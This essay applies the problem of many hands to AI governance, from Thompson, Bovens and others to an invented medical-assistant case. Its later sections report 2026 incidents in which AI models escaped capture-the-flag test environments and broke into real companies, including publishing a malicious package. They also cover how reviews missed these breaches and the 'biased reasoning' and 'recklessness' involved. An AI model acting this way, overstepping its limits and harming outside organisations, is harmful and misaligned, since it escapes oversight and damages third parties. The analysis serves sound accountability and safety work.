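# The problem of many hands in the governance of AI risk

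## What the problem of many hands is

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome when many people or organisations contributed to it. The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980, when writing about government officials. Scholars of public administration, engineering ethics and computing have since studied it. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because few AI products come from one company alone.

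In an invented case, a hospital group has an AI assistant on its website that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A developer trained the underlying model, and a testing firm hired by the developer checked it for dangerous medical advice. A software company built the assistant on top of the model, and a cloud provider runs it. One Friday night the cloud provider moves the assistant to a newer version of the model, as its contract allows. The new version handles doses badly in Portuguese, and over the weekend the assistant tells several patients to take twice their proper dose of a blood thinner, and two of them die.

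Each of the five organisations has some defence. The developer had warned in its documentation that the new version was weaker outside English. The testing firm had tested in English because that was what the developer had paid for. The software company had tried the assistant in Portuguese, but only the old version. The cloud provider had sent notice of the change to a mailbox that nobody at the software company read. At the hospital, a nurse saw an odd answer on Saturday morning and filed a ticket, which the IT desk opened on Monday. The two patients would probably be alive if any one of the five had done a little more, but it is hard to describe any one of these lapses as killing them.

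### Thompson's argument

Political philosophers of the 1970s who wrote about public officials mostly asked about "dirty hands": whether a leader may do something for the public good that would be wrong in private life. The leader in those discussions gathers the facts and decides alone. In practice, many officials draft, advise on, approve, pass on and carry out a decision, and Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that this makes it difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. People usually responded by blaming either whoever was at the top or everybody, and Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility.

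Hierarchical responsibility, which blames the person at the top, always identifies someone to blame. But rank is a poor guide to who did what. A minister who knew nothing can take the blame while an adviser who knew a good deal goes free. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, observed that political leaders who "take responsibility" typically face few consequences, and that their doing so often cuts short the search for others who were responsible.

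Collective responsibility, which blames everybody in an organisation, makes all its members equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) points out that it does not really avoid individuals either, because when a court punishes an organisation, particular people bear the penalty and particular officials have to carry out the reforms. Thompson accepts fining organisations but thinks fines are not enough on their own.

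The alternative is personal responsibility. A person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it (the causal criterion) and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion). These are the criteria of everyday morality. Thompson claims that they still work inside large organisations if people stop accepting bad excuses, so most of his argument concerns excuses.

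People in organisations are replaceable, so they can often say truthfully, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This excuse relies on the ordinary test of causation, by which a person causes an outcome only if it would not have happened without what they did. The testing firm, for instance, could say that if it had refused an English-only contract, the developer would have hired a rival. If this excuses the firm, it would also have excused the rival, which could have pointed to the firm or another competitor. Each excuse depends on treating someone else as the one who would have been responsible, though they could make the same excuse. Once we accept it from one party, we have no ground for refusing it from the next, so nobody is responsible, including the one who actually did the work.

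Thompson repairs the test, drawing on the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. On his version, an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond Control*, discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson that shows why some such repair is needed. Three people, unaware of each other, each pour a dose of some substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. Under a strict test, none of the three caused the poisoning, because the other two doses would have been enough. Van de Poel and Sand find that plainly wrong. They suggest asking only whether there is some possible scenario in which the person's dose would have made the difference, though they allow that this test may be too weak.

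This causal test is probably too weak to settle much by itself, because under it nearly everyone who worked on an AI product is a cause of what the product does. Thompson avoids this problem by separating causation from responsibility. Being a cause only makes a person a candidate for responsibility, and who stands out among the candidates depends on what others were entitled to expect of them. An oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the rig's crew did and still deserve singling out, because the executive neglected a duty. It also helps to ask about something smaller than the whole disaster. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage of an oil spill, but some individual skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well.

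Ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be to blame without having foreseen that a particular drilling crew would ignore a particular procedure. It is enough that such mistakes were likely, as they are wherever people are under strong pressure to finish fast. The software company did not know about the switch on Friday night, but it knew that its provider could change versions, and it had nobody reading the mailbox.

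Having few options changes what officials are responsible for but does not remove their responsibility. Officials who say "I had no choice" generally mean that they did not choose their options, and the claim is seldom literally true. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides what to do with the cargo, even though he did not choose the storm. Similarly, regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could still have insisted on more spending on safety to match the risk.

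### When the harm is bigger than the faults

Thompson strongly favors holding individuals responsible, but he concedes in his 2017 essay that the total blame may still fall short of the harm even after we reject every bad excuse, find everyone who made a mistake, and give each person the blame they deserve. Quite ordinary mistakes can lead to extraordinary damage, as in a financial crisis or an oil spill.

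Thompson therefore turns from the outcome to the design of the organisation that produced it. Trying to identify past designers runs into the same problem, since an organisation's structure grows out of many decisions over many years, and the people who knew about a defect often lacked the power to fix it. Thompson instead proposes appointing particular people to monitor the structure in future and to change it, or recommend changes, when it looks dangerous. If they neglect that task, it will be clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson acknowledges the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people, but oversight would be their only job.

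Overseers have to be both independent and knowledgeable. These requirements mirror the volitional criterion, since a dependent overseer acts under pressure and an uninformed one acts in ignorance. They are also hard to meet together, because people learn about an organisation's bad habits mostly from working there for years and from friends on the inside, and those friendships make them less independent.

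Two of Thompson's cases show how hard the tension is to escape. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a single US agency, the Minerals Management Service, both promoted offshore drilling and policed its safety. The government later split the agency into three to separate the conflicting tasks, but the people who understand drilling best still come from the drilling industry. Before the 2008 crash, analysts at the credit rating agencies knew that securities with top ratings were almost worthless, but rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. A firm that tests AI models for the companies that make them is in much the same position, because it depends on those companies for both access and income.

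For oil drilling, Thompson favours a separate council of citizens beside the expert regulator, with rules about which body prevails when they disagree. Adding an overseer above the regulator would raise the question of who oversees that overseer, and so on without end. The council seems sensible, but it eases the tension without removing it, because the citizens, though independent, will still have to rely on others for their facts.

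Thompson is most critical of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. In its 567-page report, the commission gave a full account of what had gone wrong in the US government but declined to blame any individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson accepts that avoiding blame made political sense but thinks it spoiled the analysis. The commission attributed much of the failure to a lack of imagination. When it discussed management, it described failures to share information without saying who had failed to share it, so a reader who wanted to redesign the responsible office could not tell which office that was.

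There is a reasonable case for leaving blame out. Air accident investigators do so, partly because witnesses then talk more freely, but their reports still record who did what and when, and Thompson asks for little more than that. The names need not be public, but without knowing who made each decision and what alternatives they had, nobody can tell a failing official from a failing structure. Naming an overseer also does little if that person lacks power. The commission recommended a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordination, but by Thompson's account the new director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job needed.

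### Answering to somebody

People can be responsible for something without having to answer for it, and vice versa. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a definition many writers now use. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, a regulator, a superior or a journalist.

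Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, is necessary, and some think judgement is enough. Bovens considers it essential, though the consequences need not be formal and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anybody, but can pass findings to a parliament that has the power to do so. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to appear in court over allegations of nepotism and corruption, and the publicity alone did great damage to her career.

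The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes much of what organisations call accountability, including openness. A developer that posts its test results on a website has informed the public, but it is not accountable to anyone until a particular body can question the results and act on the answers.

An actor may also have to answer to too many forums. A court may ask whether a public agency kept the law, an auditor whether it wasted money, and a newspaper whether it was fair, and an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy another. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. It is the reverse of the problem of many hands, and the two can occur together, with several forums watching several actors and each forum assuming that another is watching the matter.

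In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Bovens set out four strategies for a forum that faces many hands inside one organisation. The corporate strategy treats the organisation as a single person and leaves it to handle its internal affairs. Outsiders don't have to work out who did what, but a fine may fall on shareholders or taxpayers while the people who made the decision have moved to other jobs. The hierarchical strategy makes the person at the top answer for everyone below, but, as Thompson pointed out, that person often did not know and could not have known what those below were doing.

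The collective strategy lets the forum call any member to account for the whole. That can be fair when a small board decides everything together, but it is hardly fair to a junior clerk. Nobody may take responsibility for a duty that everyone shares. *Research funders' roles and perceived responsibilities*, a study of Swedish funders of clinical research, raises this worry about healthcare organisations. The individual strategy has each person answer for their own contribution. It fits best with ordinary ideas of justice, but it is slow because the forum must reconstruct who did what. It also runs into Thompson's limit, since the individual faults may add up to less than the harm.

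### Between organisations

Inside a ministry or a company, an investigator can follow the lines of authority upwards until they meet. In the medicine case, the lines of authority in the five organisations don't meet, and the organisations are linked by contracts that each bind only two of them. The hospital group can sue the software company, but it has no contract with the testing firm and may never have heard of it. An investigator using the hierarchical strategy, which has its faults but could always identify one person inside a single organisation, would therefore end up with five. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises the same difficulty about automated cars: distributed networks with no clear hierarchy often develop them, and it is hard to say in advance who has command responsibility.

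The remaining strategies also work less well. The corporate strategy identifies five companies, each of which can account for only part of what happened. The individual strategy needs evidence from five sets of records, each protected by a different company's lawyers. A regulator could in principle take the place of the missing superior, but only if its powers cover all five companies, and a health regulator's powers seldom extend to a cloud provider or a testing firm.

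The Deepwater Horizon spill illustrates the problem. Three companies worked on the well. BP managers approved riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards allowed. Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws, and Transocean, which operated the rig, skipped a certification that might have caught them. When the rig exploded, killing 11 people, the workers did not know who was in charge. Several government agencies shared oversight, and none had overall authority. The government made BP responsible for the clean-up and for compensating victims without waiting for the blame to be divided. Thompson noted that by 2014, investigations and legal proceedings had still not fully settled which companies and individuals were responsible. Other fields assign a lead responsibility in advance, giving one named party a duty to see to the overall outcome. The laws on tall buildings,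 self-driving cars and nuclear power do this in different ways.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing makes the separation between organisations worse, because teams and companies build software from modules that other teams and companies wrote. Her leading example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose overdoses killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Nissenbaum listed three barriers to accountability besides many hands: developers present bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as though it were a moral agent, and companies own software while denying liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited the same four barriers for machine learning. The three additional barriers are closely tied to the problem of many hands, because each gives an organisation in the chain a way to deflect responsibility.

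### Two definitions

Philosophers at Dutch universities have tried to define the problem more precisely, in two ways that do not always agree. A 2015 book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defines it as a situation in which a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members can. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews outlines the book's account.

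This version is precise, but it requires a collective, and the five organisations may not be one because they share no aim beyond their contracts. The book calls a group without a common purpose an "occasional collection" if one could still reasonably expect its members to organise themselves to avoid a harm. Its example is a manure processing facility in the Netherlands that involved farmers, agricultural organisations, a ministry and the European Community. Whether the medicine case qualifies depends on whether anyone could reasonably have expected the five firms to coordinate on Portuguese, and people will disagree about that.

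The same group had earlier proposed a looser definition, using climate change as the example. It defined the problem of many hands as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility, without requiring a collective. Whether a gap is problematic depends on the purpose of assigning responsibility. People may want to blame those who deserve it, compensate the victims, or prevent the harm from happening again, and a distribution can serve one of these purposes while failing another.

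It also depends on the sense of "responsibility". The 2015 book separates five senses. Three are backward-looking, in that a party may have to account for a harm, deserve blame for it, or have to make it good. The other two are forward-looking, in that a party may have an obligation to bring something about, or the virtue of taking its obligations seriously. Van de Poel and Sand explain the forward-looking obligation with the philosopher Robert Goodin's idea of "seeing to it". A person who sees to something makes sure that some process will bring it about, checks from time to time that the process still works, and steps in when it does not. They need not do the work personally, and the thing may still go wrong through bad luck even if they have done all this properly.

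The forward-looking sense is more revealing in the medicine case. Many parties could be blamed after the weekend, but nobody beforehand had the task of ensuring that the assistant gave correct doses in every language it supported, after every change of version. That gap existed on the Thursday, before anyone was harmed, and a careful reader of the contracts could have found it. This is a good reason to prefer the looser definition for questions of AI governance, because it lets people look for the problem in advance without first deciding whether five companies make up a moral agent.

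### The machine that nobody can predict

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes a related problem in the ethics of AI that has a different cause. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer is responsible for defects and the operator for how it is used. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias argues that as such machines spread, society must either give them up, which is unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

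One person who built and ran such a machine alone could still face Matthias's gap, whereas the problem of many hands can arise without any learning machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume on AI, illustrates the problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had given the captain no warning lights. According to the chapter, nobody is responsible in a responsibility gap, while with many hands several people are responsible but it is unclear who is responsible for what. This distinction is helpful but a little too neat, because if Thompson is right, even a perfect investigation that settled every person's share could leave a harm greater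 than all the shares combined.

*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* attributes responsibility gaps in AI to fragmented institutions rather than to anything mysterious about machines. *Diffused responsibility*, on software that helps doctors make decisions, attributes them to spreading responsibility and managing the spread badly. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither rules out that a system will someday do something no one could have foreseen. But Thompson's treatment of ignorance challenges Matthias's argument. For Thompson, an executive remains responsible even if no one could have foreseen the exact mistake, provided mistakes of that kind were likely. The maker of a lift that learns by trial and error cannot predict which passenger it will strand, but can certainly predict that it will sometimes err. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which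 allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

### Is there too much responsibility?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, and that extra wrongdoers may multiply responsibility instead of dividing it. This is a serious objection to the assumption, made so far, that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people are involved. If guilt did shrink in this way, a murderer could get rid of most of it by recruiting helpers. All five organisations may therefore be fully responsible for the two deaths, in which case there is no shortage of responsibility.

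In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener (2024) builds on this to argue that AI creates an abundance of responsibility. On his account, a person must answer for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type. The model case is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck, not negligence. It would be appalling for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and he owes the parents at least an explanation.

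Kiener then supposes that Carol writes software for a self-driving car that occasionally misclassifies a gap in fog as a clear road and makes the car speed up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day, the software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan each partly caused the whole crash, and each must answer for all of it, even though how much blame they deserve may vary with their contributions.

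The objection looks right about blame, and it defeats the argument that a small enough contribution excuses the contributor. But the problem of many hands remains for the forum. As Kiener goes on to say, when a great many people are answerable, nobody has the means to hold them all to account, and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. A weak point in Kiener's account is its assumption that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general obligation to guard against its normal risks, which the testing firm's lawyers would contest.

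Whatever is true of blame, money and effort can be divided into shares. The families can recover their loss only once, so somebody has to decide how much each of the five organisations pays. If all five have a full duty to check the Portuguese answers, each has some reason to suppose that one of the other four is doing it.

### Four questions to put to a case

These arguments yield four questions about any case of harm, or near-harm, that involves several parties. The first is who could have prevented it, which covers Thompson's causal criterion and the part of the volitional criterion that concerns what options a party really had. The second is who knew enough to prevent it, or would have known but for negligence. The third is who had a forward-looking duty to see that it was prevented. The fourth is who had to answer to whom afterwards, in Bovens's sense of answering to a forum with the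 power to ask questions and to act. For the medicine case, the answers are roughly as follows.

| | Could it have prevented the harm? | Did it know enough? | Did it have a duty to? | To whom must it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, by holding the new version back | It knew of the weakness, but not of this hospital | Only a general one, which it may dispute | Its customers, and a regulator if one has powers over models |
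| Testing firm | Perhaps, by insisting on more languages | No, it tested only English | Only what its contract listed | The developer, which pays it |
| Software company | Yes, by retesting after the change | It would have, had anyone read the notice | Yes, under its contract with the hospital group | The hospital group, and possibly a court |
| Cloud provider | Yes, by delaying the switch | No, it did not know what the assistant was for | To give notice, which it did | The software company |
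| Hospital group | Yes, by taking the assistant offline on Saturday | One nurse had a suspicion | Yes, to its patients | Patients' families, the health regulator, the courts and the press |

All five could have done something. The developer knew the most about the model's weakness but had the least to do with these patients. The hospital group, which will face most of the questions, did not know there was a new version.

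## AI models that broke into real companies during safety tests in 2026

In a real case in 2026, AI models made by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached the open internet from test environments built by a startup called Irregular, and broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The tests themselves did the harm, which makes this a worse failure than the one in the medicine case, where the testing firm missed a danger because its contract covered only English.

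Irregular is an evaluation partner, an outside firm that builds or runs tests of a developer's models. The tests discussed here measure how well a model can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the testers hide a piece of information, the flag, in a simulated computer network, and the model has to break in and find it. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from hacking, since these would hide what it can do. This is safe only if the model cannot reach systems outside the simulation, but some of Irregular's environments allowed it to.

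### The four Anthropic incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then went back through its old records to check whether anything similar had happened to it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations. The first two it reached had not noticed an intruder.

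In one incident, Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, and attacked it in four runs, getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside computers installed it in less than an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used what it obtained there to go further into that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model searched widely for a substitute target, entered one company's systems, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

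A fourth incident, the earliest of them, came to light later. The July review, which relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, had missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Staff found that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had tried and failed to abort its task. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September. By then it had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

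The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months. The four incidents took place over seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching live would have had hours to step in. Checking a small random sample afterwards would probably have missed the problem, because the July review found only six bad runs in 141,006. If Anthropic had inspected a random 1 per cent of runs, its chance of picking any of the six would have been about 6 per cent.

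### Who controlled what

Anthropic and Irregular each controlled part of what could have kept the models in.

| Safeguard | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own hacking safeguards | Anthropic | Switched off on purpose, as such tests require |
| The prompt | Anthropic | Stated that there was no internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| The test environment | Irregular | Had an open internet connection |
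| The fictional company's name | Irregular | Matched a real web address in one test |
| A check of the connection before each run | Either company could have done it | Neither found the open connection |
| Live monitoring of the run | Either company could have done it | Neither stopped a run |

Either company could have prevented the break-ins, but by Anthropic's account neither knew about the open connection until late July. It is much less clear which of them had a duty to find out. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with its partner and, elsewhere in the same post, to a "misconfiguration". A misconfiguration is a setting that somebody got wrong, in this case in Irregular's environment, whereas a misunderstanding means that the two companies had different ideas of what the setting was supposed to be, so the fault lies in their communication.

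Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is compatible with both. It describes the internet access as unintentional, but also argues that realistic tests sometimes require controlled access, and promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers. Neither company's account identifies the team or person who was supposed to confirm that the connection was closed. Thompson criticised the 11 September commission for the same omission.

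In its defence, Irregular says that its engineers usually check that a fictional company name is not already in use, and that the real domain in this case was obscure. It also says that the model's instructions gave it the addresses of the simulated target, and that it kept to them in the vast majority of runs. By its account, incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps in. It adds that monitoring was hard because ordinary security tools flag nearly all the hacking that such a test normally involves.

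These points explain why the problem was hard to spot once the tests were running, but they explain less well why nobody tested the connection beforehand. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes one security expert who called such testing a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular does mention that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. By Thompson's standard for ignorance, neither the firm that accepted such deadlines nor a developer that imposed them could treat a bad setting as unforeseeable.

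The companies also disagree about how many scenarios were involved. Irregular traces the problem to the company name used in a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reports that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. Irregular's account implies that someone made a single mistake. If Anthropic is right, the fault probably lay in how Irregular set up its environments, or in how the two companies agreed on them, and better checks on company names would not have fixed it. Anthropic's account seems safer to rely on because it is more detailed and Irregular says little about the malicious package in its post.

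Anthropic was one of several Irregular customers affected. Meta confirmed on 6 August that one of its models had behaved much like the others after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access, and promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). The next day Semafor reported that OpenAI's models had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. These incidents were separate from the Hugging Face breach, which came from a test OpenAI ran itself. Irregular says that the later disclosures all concern the issue Anthropic made public on 30 July, and that models from a few customers targeted the same real domain.

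Each developer could see only its own test runs, in which an attack on a real website might look like an isolated accident. Only Irregular, the supplier they shared, was in a position to see that models from different developers were making the same mistake. It missed the pattern, and a developer found the problem by reviewing old transcripts.

### From a bad setting to a badly behaved model

In July Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in what the model itself has learned to do. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, and it said they had therefore assumed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised that its target was real, which gave the company some optimism about later models.

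By the end of August, Anthropic had begun to change its view of the incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described them as a security failure together with two alignment problems. The September assessment went further and withdrew part of the July account. Anthropic conceded that it had based strong claims about what the models believed on their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before acting.

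The researchers had meanwhile tested those claims by resampling. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it took everything for a simulation, stronger signs of reality should have stopped it. Clearer signs made the model acknowledge possible real harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the task history, were also much more likely to read them as coming from real systems.

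Anthropic named the two faults "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way favours carrying on, and "recklessness", which means persisting with a task even when this could do harm. The models showed these faults to different degrees. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped of its own accord in July's account carried on in most of the resampled runs, so the original stop had been lucky.

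The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* read the September disclosure as showing a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. All four cases came from one partner's environments, which supports this reading. Irregular likewise thinks its name-matching incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, and it is probably right, since models from several developers attacked that site. But the argument does not extend to the malicious package. When Anthropic rebuilt a version of that scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, while seven other Claude models did so in 12 to 39 per cent. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the absolute rates mean little, but the models can still be compared because all eight faced the same auditor.

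Anthropic also looked for a cause in its training. It found no single one, but it now calls removing some exercises from the training of Mythos 5 a mistake that likely contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. The exercises, which were early versions, were meant to teach a model to respect boundaries, for instance by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without them. The version without them, which was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions, did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

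This finding adds a cause that only Anthropic controlled. Irregular had no part in training Mythos 5 and could not have known that a safer version existed. But Irregular is no less responsible than before. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have occurred in a properly sealed environment, so the open connection remains a cause of all four. The training decision is a less certain cause, and it may have contributed to one incident at most, because older models trained differently also broke into real companies. If Zimmerman is right that extra wrongdoers add to the total responsibility without reducing anyone's share, the September findings show that Anthropic was responsible for more than it had acknowledged in July.

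Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, the documents in which it reports how a new model performed in testing. This also weakens any claim that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Like the maker of Matthias's lift, Anthropic could not have predicted the particular error, but it knew that its models' reasoning sometimes led them to break a rule, and it put them in a test that rewards persistence.

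Describing a model's behavior as "recklessness" can lead people to blame the computer, which is one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. Anthropic mostly avoids this by tracing the fault back to its own training. A company less willing to publish its mistakes could stop at saying the model was reckless.

### Taking responsibility for the fixes

Near the end of its July post, Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to the practice of blameless postmortems, in which engineers study a failure without looking for someone to punish. Anthropic was accepting forward-looking responsibility, meaning responsibility for making the fixes, and not admitting sole fault. The quoted sentence also acknowledges that many factors contributed, and the words "as if" leave open how the blame is divided.

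This is sensible as a rule for preventing harm. When two companies could each check a connection, a good way to make sure someone does is for one of them to act as though the other did not exist. In the post, Anthropic commits to securing every part of its evaluation pipeline, including its work with partners. It also promises wider monitoring of transcripts, better tools for investigation and more rigorous checks on vendors.

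The promise is weak because Anthropic made it to nobody in particular, and a blog post does not create a forum in Bovens's sense. If Anthropic dropped its checks on vendors next year, no reader of the post would have the right to find out. The promise also does not answer backward-looking questions, such as who should compensate the organisations that suffered the break-ins.

Irregular answers mainly to its customers, who can withdraw their business. Anthropic did pause external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for a time. But a customer is not a very demanding judge of the firm if it shared in the failure, wants the tests to continue and publicly thanks the firm for its cooperation.

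### Congress and METR

Members of Congress began asking questions within two weeks. On 10 August, 22 House Democrats signed a letter to Anthropic and 29 signed one to OpenAI (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They asked how the models had got out of their test environments and what Anthropic had changed since, and they called for hearings.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. Representative Greg Casar, who had led the first effort, called the reply insufficient in a second letter dated 2 September. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs or confirmed that the three known incidents were the only ones. He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed strange network traffic before 23 July, whether the companies had kept network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". The last question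 is the most useful in the correspondence because it is about who had the duty before the harm occurred. Casar also observed that Anthropic's reply gave no indication that its own systems would have caught the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

Casar set a deadline of 15 September. Anthropic's assessment, published on 9 September, met some of his demands by disclosing the fourth incident and the results of the resampling experiments. The letters could embarrass Anthropic but carried no direct consequence. Individual members of Congress cannot oblige a company to answer a letter, because the power to issue subpoenas lies with committees.

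A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, with the Hugging Face breach as its main subject. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested a rule for developers: "if you break it, you pay for it." The rule is easiest to apply when a developer tests its own model on its own computers. In the Irregular cases, the developer could blame its partner for breaking the test environment, while the partner could respond that the developer's model carried out the break-in.

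METR is the forum with the best access to the facts. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks. Anthropic intends to give METR as long as it needs, but an extension requires Anthropic's consent as well as METR's.

Before the investigation properly began, Anthropic found the missed transcripts while preparing material for METR, and through them discovered the January break-in. Its own review had already finished and had reported three incidents. Having to hand the records to an outsider made the company look again, which is decent evidence that a forum can do some good even without the power to punish.

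METR's freedom to report varied across its other work for Anthropic in the same months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the company's August report, states that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that there were redactions, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation to test the company's models before release, so it faces the tension that Thompson described between an overseer's knowledge and its independence.

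As of 23 November, the list of updates on METR's website included no report on the four incidents, though METR does not publish everything there. The first eight weeks would have ended in early November.

The two forums depend on each other because Congress lacks the transcripts that METR can see, and METR lacks Congress's power to impose consequences. Casar asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full and to say whether it would hold back comparable training runs until the review was complete. METR's president, Chris Painter, appeared at the September hearing and stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. The split between the forums is a mild form of Bovens's problem of many eyes, made harder by Anthropic's control over much of what passes between them.

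### Whether extra layers make tests safer

Anthropic's main remedy is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does little damage. The company admitted in August that it had been relying largely on one safeguard, the configuration of the test environment. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices that it also follows internally.

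By default, tests must run in an isolated environment with no internet access. Before a test starts, the partner should have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision. The partner should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because models given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. Every prompt should state what is in and out of bounds as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment that may be false. During the test, an automated monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds and alert a person.

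The argument for layered checks is that a second check can catch what the first misses. Suppose Irregular and Anthropic check separately for open connections, and each misses one in ten. If the misses are independent, only one open connection in a hundred will get past both companies.

The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this kind of reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that extra safeguards can backfire in several ways. A single cause may defeat all of them at once. People who know that others are also on guard may do less themselves, which Sagan called social shirking. An organisation that feels well protected may also take bigger risks. Shirking alone can outweigh the benefit of a second check. If each company relaxes because the other is checking, and each now misses four open connections in ten,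 both will miss sixteen in a hundred, which is more than one careful company would miss alone.

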